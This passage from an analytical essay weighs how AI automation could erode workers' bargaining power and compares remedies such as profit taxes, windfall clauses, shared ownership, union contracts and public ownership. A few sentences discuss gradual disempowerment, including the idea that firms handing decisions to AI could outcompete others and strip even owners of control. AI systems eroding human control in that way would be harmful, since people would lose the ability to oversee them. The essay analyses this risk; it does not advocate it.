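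These scenarios assume that AI will keep improving while institutions weaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment. It may not hold, because data centres need reliable power and enforceable contracts, which a collapsing state may not provide. Workers would also keep their votes for some time after losing their jobs, and could use them to slow the process.

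### Where Marxists and AI researchers part

Both traditions hold that people get decent treatment partly because somebody needs their work, and neither would rely on owners' goodwill instead. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, also expects rich people to use it to replace workers and make most people poorer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," and argues that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth too.

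Marx and the economist David Ricardo differed on whether capital can do without labour. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) reports that Marx thought mass technological unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because profit depends on wage labour and displaced workers become so cheap to hire that employers have little reason to buy expensive robots. Ricardo, writing half a century before *Capital*, took the danger more seriously because he saw that owners could keep the gains from machinery without spending them in ways that create jobs.

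On this point, Ricardo's view seems to fit AI better. Low wages deter automation only while a robot costs more than the lowest wage a person can live on. If a robot could pack boxes for $1 an hour, a packer in a rich country could not undercut it and still pay her rent.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (Timcke, 2026) defends a more orthodox Marxist position. In Marx's theory only labour creates *surplus value*, the source of profit, so an economy that replaces workers with machines tends to become less profitable. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025. Timcke interprets this boom as a response to weak profits elsewhere and doubts that the investors will earn their money back. He reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had reached $47 billion by mid-2026. This shows strong demand, but revenue isn't profit, and the leading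 AI companies have not published audited accounts.

Workers would not be safe even if Timcke is right about the investors. Many people who invested in British railways in the 1840s lost their money, but the railways stayed and put the stagecoaches out of business. The theory of surplus value would also be little help to a packer if robots ran every warehouse. Owners whose machines grow food and build houses could trade with each other and live well, whether or not a Marxist would call their gains profit.

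The two traditions also disagree about who ends up in charge. In Marx's account the owners do, but Kulveit and colleagues think owners could lose power too, because firms and governments that let AI make their decisions may outcompete those that don't. Owners would then have their own reason to support the researchers who want to solve control first, while the packers could lose out either way.

Marx expected industry to strengthen workers eventually by bringing them together in large factories. AI could disperse them before they had won anything. If workers' leverage is going to shrink, they will get better terms by bargaining early. Workers in the first row of the table could demand shares in the firm in exchange for accepting the new machines, but those in the third row would have nothing to offer.

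### What the labour market shows so far

Forecasts of job losses have varied widely. Deranty and Corbin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, review several, including Frey and Osborne's prediction that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades. A later study of 32 countries rated only 14% of jobs as highly automatable. Both studies estimated what machines might be able to do, which does not reliably predict what employers will pay for.

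Payroll records are better evidence. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, based on data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The fall among young workers was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

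In an update of August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they do not claim that AI is putting people out of work across the economy. After 2022, higher interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily in the pandemic also hurt young programmers. The study compares workers within firms, which removes some of these effects, but not the effect of a slump that hits beginners in one occupation harder than everyone else.

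By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in Denmark by the end of 2024. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but only a small part of that gain turned into higher pay. But these results predate AI agents that can do long tasks on their own, and Danish workers have strong unions.

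These findings don't fit the bargaining example well. In the example, wages fall before anyone loses a job, but the 2025 American study found much clearer effects on employment than on pay. One explanation is that employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut current employees' wages. If so, beginners lose first, because they have no job to defend and usually no union. A union that represents only existing staff might even agree to a hiring stop in place of wage cuts.

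### How wages could still rise

Economists have good reasons to doubt that automation must lower wages. Cheaper products can raise demand enough to increase an industry's employment for decades, as happened in textiles. Liu cites James Bessen's finding that this effect reversed once people had bought about as much cloth as they wanted. AI could also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If an AI system writes a hundred contracts a day and the law requires a lawyer to approve each one, lawyers will be in demand.

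Even an AI system that did everything better than people might leave them with work. Chips and electricity are limited, so it could make sense to use them for designing drugs and let people pack boxes. Economists call this comparative advantage. Employers would then pay workers no more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same job. If drug companies bid up the price of chips until the computing for an hour of packing cost $30, packers could earn up to $30 an hour. If chips became so plentiful that the computing cost $3, packers could earn no more than $3 an hour.

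Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models the long-run consequences in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, once computing can do all the work that growth depends on, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, which could be more than people earn today. But total output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers could then have almost no bargaining power even at higher wages, because a strike would barely affect total output. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

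### What each remedy would change

The bargaining example gives a rough way to compare remedies. The table gives workers' total income from all sources.

| Change | Firm can earn 60 without workers | Firm can earn 80 without workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 |
| Workers get three fifths of what a deal adds | 32 | 20 |
| Workers receive 10 from a tax on profit | 40 | 30 |
| Workers own a quarter of the shares | 45 | 40 |
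| A binding agreement stops the firm from operating without workers | 60 | 60 |

In the fourth row, the workers' fallback is 35, because they could earn 20 elsewhere and would still receive a quarter of the 60 that the firm earns without them. The other shareholders' fallback is 45, and each side gets half of the remaining 20. The figures assume that the owners accept each change without moving or closing the business.

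**Taxes and transfers** redistribute income after wages have been bargained. A proportional tax on profit applies whether or not the firm employs people, and a basic income goes to people whether or not they have a job, so in the model neither affects wages. In practice, a basic income would help workers hold out longer in a strike. Unemployment benefit raises wages because it improves the workers' fallback. When the firm can earn 60 alone, a benefit of 10 would raise wages from 30 to 35.

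Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The 2025 payment was $1,000, which helps but is not enough to live on. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that don't. A legislature can also cut the payment later, when recipients may have little leverage left except their votes.

Under a **windfall clause**, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high level, such as 1% of the world's output. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020. The promise has a low expected cost because such profits are unlikely. But 1% of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, and a company could replace many workers before it earned that much.

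The closest real example was OpenAI's profit cap. From 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Drago and Laine noted in 2025 that OpenAI was already trying to remove the limits. In October of that year, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. The nonprofit will probably do better under this arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse if it earns the enormous profits the cap was meant for. The episode also shows that a promise to share profits is weak if the company can renegotiate it as those profits become more likely.

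**Shared ownership** pays people even when nobody needs their labour, which is why the fourth row of the table does well in the last column. Who benefits depends on who the owners are. AI companies already give their employees shares, but if OpenAI belonged entirely to its staff, several thousand engineers would be very rich and the packers would be no better off. A fund that holds shares for a whole population, like Norway's, avoids this problem. Giving each citizen shares directly would too, although people who urgently need money may sell them. When Russia handed out privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, many people sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry ended up with a few owners.

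**Board seats** give workers information and a vote. A 1976 German law reserves half the supervisory board seats for workers in most companies with more than 2,000 employees, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studies a weaker rule that gives workers a third of the seats, comparing companies founded just before and just after a reform abolished it for new companies. Worker seats increased investment but had no clear effect on wages. Early warning of an automation plan could still be valuable to a union.

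**Union agreements** can keep a firm dependent on its workers. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they won runs until September 2030 and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Hollywood writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a three-year contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI or counting its output as source material.

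Such agreements come closest to the last row of the table, but only while the workers can enforce them. An employer can move a customer-service department to another country, but not a port. Competitors without an agreement may also take the business. And if automation would raise joint output, a ban gives up gains the two sides could have split, so a union with enough power might do better to accept the machines in return for shares.

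Governments and companies could also influence which machines get built. O'Neill and colleagues want AI developers to prioritize tools that extend people's abilities over agents that act in their place. In the model, such tools raise joint output without raising the firm's fallback, which is the best combination for workers. But employers don't always want this combination, as Nasmyth's machine tools show.

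### Officials as owners

**Public ownership** would go further than any of these, because all the profit would belong to the community. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons. The standard objection is that the officials in charge have interests of their own, as does a committee that acts for the workers.

The best-known version of this objection came from Milovan Djilas, a communist who had been one of the most powerful men in Yugoslavia before he broke with the party. In *The New Class*, published in 1957 while he was in prison, he argued that officials in the Soviet Union and similar states had in effect become a class of owners. Factories legally belonged to the people, but officials decided how to use them and who got the income. On this view, nationalising the AI companies would only change whose interests the systems served.

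AI could make the problem worse. Soviet officials needed workers, who could slow down or stay at home. In Poland in 1980, workers went on strike and forced the government to negotiate. Officials who controlled an automated economy would not have to fear such resistance. Like the rulers of an oil state, they would not depend on their people's work, and those people could end up poor in a rich country, as many are in Equatorial Guinea.

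Leon Trotsky anticipated some of this argument in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), but he denied that the officials were a class. They could not sell the factories or leave them to their children, so he thought workers could remove them and keep the public property. He also warned that if the officials stayed in power, they would try to turn their privileges into private property, as many did after 1991. This supports Trotsky's view that official position was a less secure form of ownership, but it also supports Djilas's view of whose interests the officials served.

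Socialists can also reply that the objection applies at least as much to private owners. Shareholders have their own interests too, and the public cannot vote them out. This is a good reason to prefer a democratic state to a private monopoly, but it is a weak one where officials control the elections or AI helps them stay in power.

A more constructive reply is to divide ownership among many people. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), John Roemer, whose test for exploitation Wright used, proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons that they could exchange only for shares in companies. People could trade one share for another and collect dividends, but they could not sell shares for cash, and their shares would return to the state when they died. Packers would own part of every AI company without a ministry running any of them, and nobody could buy their shares for cash, as happened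 in Russia. The state would still have to enforce the ban on cash sales, and shareholders with tiny stakes might struggle to control the managers.

Having strong democratic institutions before the public takes ownership of AI may matter as much as the form of ownership. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a critical press, before it found oil. Workers who want the public to own AI therefore have reason to secure independent courts, free elections and open accounts for the body that would own it while employers and governments still need their labour.
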